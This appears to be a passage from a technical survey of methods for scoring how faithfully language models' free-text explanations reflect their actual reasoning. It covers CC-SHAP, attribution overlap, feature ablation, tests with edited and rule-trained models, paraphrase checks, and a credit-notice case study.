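Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may be fooled by any model's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how judges voted on their own answers with how they voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. The bias therefore seems real, but less widespread than the earlier studies suggested.

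Sun and colleagues argue that their comparison neutralises the bias because the same model writes both continuations from the same beginning. The judge therefore can't prefer the original merely for being its own work. But the model wrote the original freely and the other version under an instruction to include an error, so the original is likely to be more probable under the model's own distribution. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), models acting as judges tend to rate text more highly if they would probably have written it themselves. The original could win for that reason, even if its steps didn't follow.

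Mistakes the model makes on its own would be especially hard to catch this way. If the model treats a false step as true, it may choose its original continuation over every damaged one, and the flawed chain will get a high step score. Pairing such mistakes with corrected continuations would show how often the judge chooses the correction. The order of the two texts can also affect a judge's choice, so each comparison should be run in both orders.

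The answer score has no such comparison. The model scores its own chain directly, so any bias it has enters the product unchanged. This is less of a problem for selection, because all the candidates come from the same model, and raising all their scores by the same proportion would not change the ranking. A bias that grows with the familiarity of the text is a greater danger, because it would push the choice back towards the most probable explanation.

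The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation only. But models share much of their training data, so they may also share preferences, and Sun and colleagues warn that agreement between such models can give a false sense of consensus. A separate judge could still be sensible for checking whether a chain's steps are sound. It would not work for PEX, where the score has to come from the hiring model's own probabilities. Another model's probabilities would show only whether A1 or B1 makes a rejection more likely under that other model.

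## Scoring explanations against signals inside the model

PEX uses the model's own probabilities, but it measures how the model reacts to an existing explanation, not how the model reached its decision. Other scores use signals from inside the model as evidence of how it decided. Gradients show how much the output would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. Attention weights show how much the network draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Researchers can also record the activity of individual internal units or switch them off. Most of these scores turn such signals into attributions, then check whether the explanation depends on or mentions the same parts of the input that the prediction depends on.

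### Two early tests of association

Some early systems tried to guarantee faithfulness by design. One model wrote an explanation of the input, and another predicted the answer from the explanation alone, so the answer could not depend on anything the explanation left out. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) showed that this design works poorly for reasoning tasks because an explanation alone often doesn't determine the answer. One question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A person's explanation was that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model that sees only this sentence and the options has to guess what the question was.

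They measured the problem with T5 models and human-written explanations. On CoS-E, which adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, showing the model the question as well as the explanation raised its accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% on one version of the dataset and from 68.63% to 80.84% on the other. For natural language inference the gain was only about one point, probably because the instructions asked annotators for self-contained explanations.

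Wiegreffe and colleagues studied single models that output both an answer and an explanation. Such a model might learn the two tasks separately and write good explanations that have nothing to do with how it answers. The researchers proposed two tests for a link between how a model produces its answer and how it produces its explanation.

The noise test adds random noise to the numbers representing the input and compares how much noise it takes for the answers and the explanations to break down. Explanation quality is measured by how much an explanation helps another model find the correct answer. If the answers failed while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely linked. On the first version of CoS-E, both held up at a noise variance of 15 and broke down at about 20. At a variance of 10, the model's explanation for the hamburger question was that eating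 a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20, it was "a hamburger is a hamburger". This is weak evidence of a link, because two unrelated processes that read the same noisy input could also fail together.

The other test compares important input tokens. With $x_i$ for the numbers representing input token $i$ and $\ell_k$ for the model's raw score for output token $k$, the importance of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{k} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1,$$

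where the sum runs over either the answer's tokens or the explanation's. They hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of input tokens that mattered most to the explanation, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. It fell further than when they hid random tokens. Hiding the tokens that mattered most to the answer likewise damaged the explanations more than hiding random ones.

The T5 models passed both tests on all three datasets. Beating random tokens is easy, though, since "hamburger" matters more than "a" to almost anything a model might write about that question. Wiegreffe and colleagues say their measurements "address only necessary and not sufficient properties" of faithfulness. Both tests also average over a dataset, so they can't rank the explanations of one prediction.

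### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, developed a comparison that works for a single explanation. Their score, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among several contributors. The method hides different sets of input tokens and averages how much the output's probability changes when a given token returns. For an input of $n$ tokens, the contribution of token $j$ is

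$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the probability of the output when the model sees only the tokens in $S$.

In the job applicant example, suppose the gap and her experience are one token each. The model's probability of rejecting her is 0.1 with neither token revealed, 0.3 with only her experience, 0.8 with only the gap and 0.9 with both. Revealing the gap adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after her experience, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The Shapley value of her experience is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

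CC-SHAP then divides each value by the sum of their absolute values, which gives about 0.81 for the gap and 0.19 for experience. It does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results. With $c^{y}$ for the contributions to the answer and $c^{e}$ for those to the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^{y} \cdot c^{e}}{\lVert c^{y} \rVert\, \lVert c^{e} \rVert}.$$

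It is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same proportions, and it can fall as low as −1. The table uses invented contributions for three candidates:

| Candidate | Contribution of the gap | Contribution of experience | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Real inputs have too many tokens to try every combination, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample some at random, and one example still takes about four minutes. They tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For post-hoc explanations in natural language inference, average scores were higher for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B (0.13, against −0.11 for the base model) and Mistral 7B (0.18, against −0.08). Falcon models did not consistently follow this pattern. Even the higher averages are close to zero, so it is hard to say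 what score would count as good.

A more basic problem with ranking candidates this way is that CC-SHAP measures which parts of the input an explanation draws on, not what the explanation claims about them. The explanation "Her 18-month gap made no difference" draws on the gap about as much as B1 does, so it could score about as well.

The contributions may also change little from one explanation to another. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the input contributions stayed almost equal when repeated runs produced different explanations. They regard this stability as an advantage, and it is one for measuring a model as a whole, but it would be a serious drawback for choosing between A1 and B1.

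*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* scored five explanations of each answer, using LIME instead of Shapley values to save time. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about everyday knowledge, cosine similarity averaged 0.077 for the worst of the five and 0.087 for the best. The range was wider, from 0.05 to 0.32, with Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order in which tokens mattered. In an example from a smaller Llama model, the answer was "windy" and depended heavily on the word "sails". The best explanation, which scored 0.25, said that wind fills sails. The worst, which scored 0.08, focused on calm seas.

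Some of this spread may be noise, because LIME draws its altered inputs at random. Scoring the same explanation several times would show how much of it is real.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and still appear consistent. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and judging faithfulness requires examining the model's inner workings.

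How much this objection matters depends on the explanation's claim. B1 is only the claim that the gap led to the rejection, so if the model accepts the applicant once the gap is removed, that is direct evidence for B1, whatever happened inside the network. The objection would apply in full to an explanation in which the model first calculated the length of the gap and then compared it with a limit, because edits to the application could not establish those steps.

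CC-SHAP's own condition is also probably not strictly necessary. To write B1, the model has to work out "18 months" from the dates in the application, but the decision may have depended only on whether there was a gap. B1 would then draw on different tokens than the decision did and still give the right reason.

### Important words as feedback

Wang and Atanasova use attributions to revise an explanation instead of scoring it. In the rewriting method described earlier, the system makes its list of important words as follows:

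1. For each token of the answer, it computes an attribution for every input token and drops the minus sign from any negative value.
2. It adds these values up over the whole answer, and then over the pieces of each word.
3. It gives the model the five words with the highest totals. The model keeps its explanation if it already uses them naturally, and otherwise rewrites it.

The best version took its attributions from the attention weights in the network's last layer and lowered measured unfaithfulness from 54.81% to 36.02%. Another version reached 36.30% using integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Using the model's own ratings of the words worked almost as well, so nearly all of the benefit was available without access to the model's internals.

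Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that models can identify what matters to their own answers. That may be right, but a short list could also help just by prompting the model to mention more of the input. Five words picked at random from a 20-word input would include the inserted word a quarter of the time, so a random list would be a useful control.

Dropping the minus signs can mislead people who read the result. Suppose the applicant's excellent degree pushed the hiring model strongly towards accepting her. "Degree" would then rank high on the list for "reject", and a rewritten explanation might cite it as a reason for turning her down.

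The gains also varied widely. On everyday-knowledge questions, feedback from attention lowered Qwen's rate from 52.74% to 26.28%, but Mistral's only from 47.03% to 42.03%. Mistral's rate was 40.34% after the first round, so the later rounds made its explanations slightly worse. Keeping every version and choosing among them at the end would guard against this.

Revising an explanation can introduce a reason that none of 20 samples contains. But a model told to use the word "gap" may include it only because the prompt asked for it, whereas a sampled explanation that mentions the gap does so without being told to. The list depends only on the input and the prediction, so a system could compute it once, use it to rank 20 samples, revise the best few, and put the old and new versions into one pool. It would then need a different score for the final choice, since the revised versions were written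 to match the list.

### Building explanations from internal signals

Attributions can also guide the generator while it writes. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes G-TEx, a system that first trains a model on a task and extracts highlight explanations from it, including some that record how words or phrases interact. It then turns the highlights into a graph, adds a layer to process it, and retrains the model to predict labels and write explanations. G-TEx improved faithfulness by up to 12.18% over the methods it was compared with, although Sun notes that the benefit can depend on the model and the task.

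Because the highlights come from the model before its second round of training, they may not match how the retrained model makes its predictions. G-TEx is also hard to compare with rewriting. Wang and Atanasova list a best unfaithfulness rate of 43.42% for G-TEx on everyday-knowledge questions and 24.32% for their own method, but they warn that the inserted words and the data may differ. An appendix to *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* gives a "total" rate of 21.18% on the same dataset. This rate may count failures among all inputs instead of only those where the prediction changed.

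Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from the network's internal units. They explain the decisions of ResNet18, an image classifier, in four steps:

1. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the prediction and picks out the ten neurons that influenced it most.
2. Another program finds the training images that activate each neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common, such as "water".
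3. The system notes where in the picture each neuron was active.
4. GPT-4 turns these notes into a paragraph.

One explanation was that the model classified a picture as "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half. Unlike the phrase-critic for bird pictures, this method could reveal that a classifier recognised a cardinal from the branch behind it, because a neuron for branches could appear in the explanation.

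To test the explanations, people read each one and chose up to five neurons from a list of descriptions. Switching off those neurons changed the predicted class in 66% of cases, compared with 19% and 20% for explanations from two other systems. People also covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, which changed the prediction in 88% of cases, compared with 50% and 60% for the other two systems.

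The neuron test favours this method because the method's explanations borrow their wording from the same descriptions that people chose from. The test shows that the text preserved useful information about the neurons, but exaggerates the method's advantage over the other systems. The image-covering test doesn't have this problem. The method can still introduce errors at every step. Annotators found unsupported content in 8% of GPT-4's paragraphs and missing information in 44%, though the prompt asked for a summary.

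### Removing shared internal features

Switching off parts of a network gives stronger evidence than measuring similarity, because it shows whether those parts affect the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to chain of thought, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

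The model first answers a question directly, then writes a chain of thought and answers again. Both times, the researchers record which features are active just as the model gives its answer. They then subtract the features active on both occasions from the direct run. With $r$ for the model's internal activity at one layer and $r_{\text{shared}}$ for the part due to the shared features, the score is the drop in the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$:

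$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r - r_{\text{shared}}).$$

A large drop means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain of thought. On a set of logic questions, the average drop was 0.145 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.642 for Qwen3 8B. The amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the drop. When overlap was above its median, the drop was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarity scores in general can mislead in this way, because an answer and an explanation can share many features that have little effect on the answer.

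As a control, Wang and colleagues removed random features that were not shared and reported drops close to zero. This control was weak for some models. On the logic questions, Llama averaged 13.4 shared features but only 4.2 that were active in the direct run alone, so there were usually too few for a control set of equal size. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B had plenty of these unshared features. Removing shared features caused drops of 0.169 and 0.123, compared with 0.096 and 0.040 for random unshared ones. The shared features still mattered more, but the difference was smaller than the main results suggest.

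The test uses one chain of thought per question and does not check the claims in its text. Some features that mattered to an answer did not appear in the chain. If A1 and B1 each came before the answer "reject", they might well activate similar features at that point and get similar scores.

A version more useful for ranking explanations would look for features that represent employment gaps and experience, suppress each in turn, and check whether the model still rejects the applicant. This would be similar to editing the application, but without having to rearrange its dates. However, someone would have to work out what each feature represents, and automated descriptions like the ones Wang and colleagues use could be wrong.

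### Ranking candidates by their overlap with attributions

A simpler method compares the attributions with the reasons that each candidate gives. Let $w_j$ be the contribution of feature $j$ to the prediction, and let $m_j(e)$ be 1 if candidate $e$ gives that feature as a reason and 0 otherwise. One possible score is

$$F(x, y, e, M) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, m_j(e)}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j m_j(e)}}.$$

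This score is also a cosine similarity, but it depends on the claims in the candidate explanation. "Her gap made no difference" gets no credit for the gap, and strict paraphrases such as B1 and B2 get the same score if the reader recognises the reasons in them. The table uses the Shapley values from the earlier example and a second, invented set of attributions.

| Candidates | Gap 0.65, experience 0.15 | Gap 0.30, experience 0.50 |
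|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| B1, B2, B3 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The B candidates score better with the attributions in the middle column, and C scores better with those on the right. C scores higher than the B candidates once experience contributes more than about 41% as much as the gap. That threshold comes from the formula, and a developer who cared more about completeness or minimality might want a different one.

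The larger problem is that attribution methods disagree. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* ranked the same sets of five explanations with LIME and with a version of integrated gradients, on more than 10,000 questions. The same explanation came first under both methods about 20% of the time, and the top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though the paper calls this moderate agreement.

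Neither LIME nor integrated gradients is the single correct method. LIME measures how the prediction changes when words are removed, while the results of integrated gradients depend on the neutral input chosen as a starting point. Researchers also dispute whether high attention means that a token was important. A ranking from only one method may therefore reflect a feature of that method rather than of the model.

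Even perfect attributions to individual tokens might not show which explanation is more faithful. The applicant's gap and her two years' experience may both come from the same employment dates. If so, attributing most of the prediction to those dates supports A1 as much as B1. Only a change that affects the gap but not her experience can distinguish them, so attributions are more useful for deciding which features to edit than for choosing an explanation. If several methods identify the employment dates as important, the company can use its extra model runs to test different versions of those dates and rank the candidates by the results.

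## Testing the faithfulness scores themselves

Researchers test a faithfulness score by constructing cases in which they have reason to believe one explanation is more faithful than another, then checking whether the score ranks them correctly. They rely on such cases because nobody can observe a model's true reason for a prediction, so people can't label explanations by faithfulness to create a test set. Human ratings would only show whether a score tracks plausibility, and two scores could agree because they share a flaw.

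### Explanations made worse on purpose

One way to construct such a case is to withhold inputs that the generator needs. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, used a version of natural language inference in which the premise is a photograph. A classifier predicted the label, and a separate generator wrote an explanation from the photograph, the hypothesis and the label. The researchers then gave the generator only one of these three inputs and checked whether each faithfulness score fell.

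| What the generator received | Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) | Noise test | FTC | Similarity to human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 | 0.233 |
| Photograph only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 | 0.120 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 | 0.097 |

Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals (FTC) is the paper's own score. A language model rewrites the hypothesis to follow the explanation, and the score is higher the closer the classifier's new prediction is to the label that follows logically. For example, the explanation "The dog is an animal" turns "The dog is barking at the girl" into "The animal is barking at the girl". A classifier that accepts the first sentence for that reason should also accept the second.

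LAS, a score designed to correct for label leakage, was highest for explanations written without the photograph or the hypothesis. This is a serious failure, and Sia and colleagues suggest that frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction.

Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because the score in the last column also fell in all three cases, even though it measures only how closely the text resembles a human explanation. The test therefore can't distinguish a faithfulness score from a measure of ordinary quality. Sia and colleagues also acknowledge that having all three inputs does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

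Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested scores based on how much an explanation helps a simulator predict the answer it explains. As the ideal explanation, which ought to get the highest possible score, they used the predicted label itself, but it raised some scores only slightly. In natural language inference, supplying the label raised the score by only 9.1 points when the simulator was a pretrained language model, probably because that simulator could already guess most of the answers. The gain was 54.8 points with a simulator that had no pretraining.

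The researchers also ran a small version with five people and 50 questions. They replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp") to stop people from using what they knew about language. The gain from seeing the label rose from 51.6 to 71.6 points.

This is a reasonable check of whether a score detects support for an answer, but it would be a perverse check of faithfulness, because a score could pass only by rating the single word "reject" above B1. Chan and colleagues recognise that the label reveals very little about the model's reasoning, and they recommend that future work move beyond such scores.

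### Models with edited facts

The Berlin and London models provide a better-controlled comparison, because the researchers know which false fact they gave each model. Zaman and Srivastava took pairs of explanations, $u_i$ faithful and $v_i$ unfaithful, for the same prediction by the same edited model $M$. They measured how often a score $F$ ranked the faithful one higher:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i, y_i, u_i, M) > F(x_i, y_i, v_i, M)\big].$$

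They call this diagnosticity. A score that ordered each pair at random, without ties, would get 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. Four of the scores come from tests of chain of thought that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. The first test cuts the chain short, the second adds a mistake to it, and the third replaces it with dots. In these three, the chain counts as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The fourth paraphrases the chain, which counts as unfaithful if the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava used graded versions of these tests, based on how much the answer's probability changed.

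In the main experiment, they edited two models by putting the false fact in the prompt. They also repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights. The results for checking facts were:

| Score | Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt edited | Gemma 2 9B, prompt edited | Qwen 2.5 7B, weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
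| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.493 |
| Cutting the chain short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.484 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.468 |
| Replacing the chain with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.459 |
| Paraphrasing the chain | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.478 |

No score did significantly better than 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations in the main experiment, but the difference was significant in only five. On the questions that need several steps, no score did significantly better than chance. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the four scores tested on them.

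Replacing the chain with dots gave the best single result, 0.824, but this score is also the least dependable. It was wrong on most pairs for Gemma, and it fell below chance for Qwen when the edit changed the weights. Zaman and Srivastava report strong agreement between the two editing methods, with a correlation of 0.91 on this task, but the correlation is −0.37 without the two scores that stayed near zero under both methods.

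A faithfulness score can get 0 either by ranking every pair wrongly or by tying on every pair, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. Ties will be common with the counterfactual test and simulatability, which give very coarse marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that graded scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones, since replacing the chain with dots got only 0.008 in its yes-or-no form. Ties could account for some or all of the difference between the two forms. For a selector, a tie leaves the choice open, while a reversed ranking leads to the wrong explanation.

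The experiment also depends on the edits having worked. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations, assuming the faithful one should be more probable. The faithful explanation was nearly always more probable in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in the analogy task. The analogy results, which include 0.345 for post-hoc CC-SHAP with Qwen and 0.898 with Gemma, are therefore hard to interpret.

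That check also implies that, for checking facts, choosing the more probable explanation would have been right almost every time, which is better than any of the seven scores. This doesn't show that maximum-likelihood decoding works in general, because the edit put "Berlin is the capital of France" into the prompt. The faithful explanation repeats that statement and the unfaithful one contradicts it, whereas A1 and B1 are both true of the applicant. The test is easier than the real problem in this respect, and the scores still did poorly.

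### Models trained on a known rule

A model trained to decide by a known rule would allow a test with two true explanations. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, chose between flats, and another, Thor, chose between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent the researchers drew five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the agent preferred the option $o$ with the higher value of

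$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

After training, the weights that the researchers inferred from the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models then reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without seeing any of their own choices, and these reports correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents whose weights had not appeared in those examples. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had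 not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues tested the models' reports, but their method would also suit a test of faithfulness scores. A researcher could train one hiring model to weight employment gaps heavily and experience lightly, and another to do the reverse. Both would reject the applicant, and both A1 and B1 would be true of her application. A good score would rank B1 higher for the first model and A1 higher for the second. A score that ranks A1 higher because it sounds natural would be wrong for the first model.

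The researcher still knows the rule only approximately. Training instils the weights imperfectly, so the researcher would have to use weights inferred from the model's choices, which would favour scores that also rely on those choices. A feature's importance in one decision also depends on the other applicants. For example, a heavy weight on gaps matters little if the other applicants have similar gaps.

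### Replacing an explanation with a paraphrase

One check needs no knowledge of the model's real reason. If $e$ and $e'$ are strict paraphrases, they make the same claim about the model, so

$$F(x, y, e, M) = F(x, y, e', M).$$

Scores computed from word probabilities will rarely be exactly equal, but B1, B2 and B3 should differ from each other much less than they differ from A1. The word-matching score described earlier fails badly, because B1 scores well above B2 and B3. The generator's own probability also fails, because it is 0.20 for A1 and 0.10 for A1's paraphrase, A2, with all three B candidates in between.

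A score that gave every explanation the same number would pass a test that only used rewording, so a useful test also needs changes in meaning. Chan and colleagues tested both. For the two scores whose simulators learned to imitate the explained model, rewording changed the result by at most 1.4 points, while altering the meaning changed it by 5 to 41 points. That is encouraging, but they reworded only the predicted label, which is at most a few words long, and a full explanation can vary in many more ways.

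Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test measures whether a model's answer changes when someone rewords its chain of thought. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, ran a version of it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model sampled ten chains for each yes-or-no question, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing among the chains that led to the majority answer. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the chosen chain, and the model answered again.

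| How the chain was chosen | Answers that changed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| At random | 6.1% |
| Most probable | 1.8% |
| Best match with the question and answer | 1.2% |

The best match was the chain with the highest sum of two numbers: the model's estimate of how well the chain fitted the question and answer, and the share of words they had in common. Most of the improvement over a random choice came from taking the most probable chain. The rates may also be too low, because the researchers kept only paraphrases that passed an automatic check that they led to the same answer.

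If a strict paraphrase changes the answer, the model was responding to the wording and not only to the reasons. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model followed the reasons, because a model that ignored its chain completely would also pass perfectly. In the same experiment, adding a mistake to the best-matching chains changed only 61% of the answers, so many answers stayed the same even when the content changed. Yeo and colleagues treat paraphrasing mainly as a test of robustness, which seems right.

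To test a faithfulness score, a researcher would have to compute it for each explanation and its paraphrase, holding the prediction fixed. People would need to check the paraphrases for small changes in scope. The test would also need near-copies with a different meaning, such as B1 with "six-month" in place of "18-month". If the score differs as much between B1 and its paraphrase B2 as between B1 and this altered version, it can't be trusted to choose between candidate explanations.

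### When two reasonable criteria disagree

Two scores could pass all these tests and still rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define this precisely. Two criteria $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if some model and input have two explanations, $e$ and $e'$, for which

$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e.$$

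Their analysis covers attributions and selections of input features, so applying it to free text is an extension.

Two common criteria for selected features are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With $s$ for the strength of the model's prediction, $x^R$ for the input with only the selected features $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them removed, they are

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

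Sufficiency should be low, because the selected features ought to support the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction ought to weaken without them. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present:

| Selected features | Model's score with only these | Model's score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
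|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency because they support the prediction slightly more on their own. Features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness because removing them weakens the prediction more. Neither result is a measurement error.

Yet another explanation does best on a criterion called infidelity, which compares the numbers in an attribution with how much the model's score changes when the input changes. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score here by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the best attribution gives those numbers and ranks features 1 and 2 highest. But that pair does worse than both pairs in the table on sufficiency (19) and comprehensiveness (14).

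In the hiring case, if her experience and her gap are the only two features, sufficiency and comprehensiveness must rank A1 and B1 the same way, because keeping only one feature means removing the other. The rankings can differ once a third feature, such as her degree, also affects the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices inside every criterion they study: which inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

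$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big],$$

where $\nu$ generates the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them. The edit-based score for free text has the same parts. The comparisons are the edits to the application, an edit counts in the explanation's favour if the mention matches the effect, and the score is the share of matches. Averaging influential and uninfluential edits separately changed only the last part, but it lowered "Other applicants were stronger" from 0.9 to 0.5.

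Evaluators must also decide what a free-text explanation means. B1 could mean that the model would have accepted the applicant without the gap, or that a gap of this length is enough for a rejection whatever else is in the application. Testing each reading requires different edits.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one concept of faithfulness but specify it differently, so the right criterion depends on what the explanation is for. Choosing a criterion by purpose is sound advice, but their framework partly assumes the shared concept, because it includes only criteria that judge a model by its outputs on compared inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank would dispute that standard, because they hold that faithfulness depends on the model's inner workings.

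### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to a case where the law states the purpose of an explanation. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their applications. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

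Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in an applicant's notice. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their two scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. The researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, but the procedure permits other choices. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval rather than how she differs from an excellent borrower. One method in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score.

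How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
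| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

Ranking the factors by the last column would fix this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty. Correcting only one factor would then change nothing, as with the hiring model that had two separate grounds for rejection, so neither factor would get any credit. Shapley values would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but say that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why those shares should decide what the applicant is told.

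The same applies to the rejected job applicant. If her explanation is meant to help her reapply, single corrections that would reverse the decision deserve priority. If it is meant to reveal discrimination, a company should also test features she can't change.

### Do tests of behaviour suit self-explanations?

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Many of these tests change the input, and according to the paper, those tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that different parts of the input contribute independently of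 each other.

They object to the first assumption because a language model can give different outputs on identical inputs. This is a problem for a test that runs each version of the input only once, but repeating the runs largely solves it. If the hiring model rejects the applicant 90% of the time whether or not she has a gap, one run with the gap and one without will still differ 18% of the time. With 50 runs of each version, the difference between the two rejection rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 20% would be unmistakable. A test that edits the input of a single model also requires no assumption about how two models reason.

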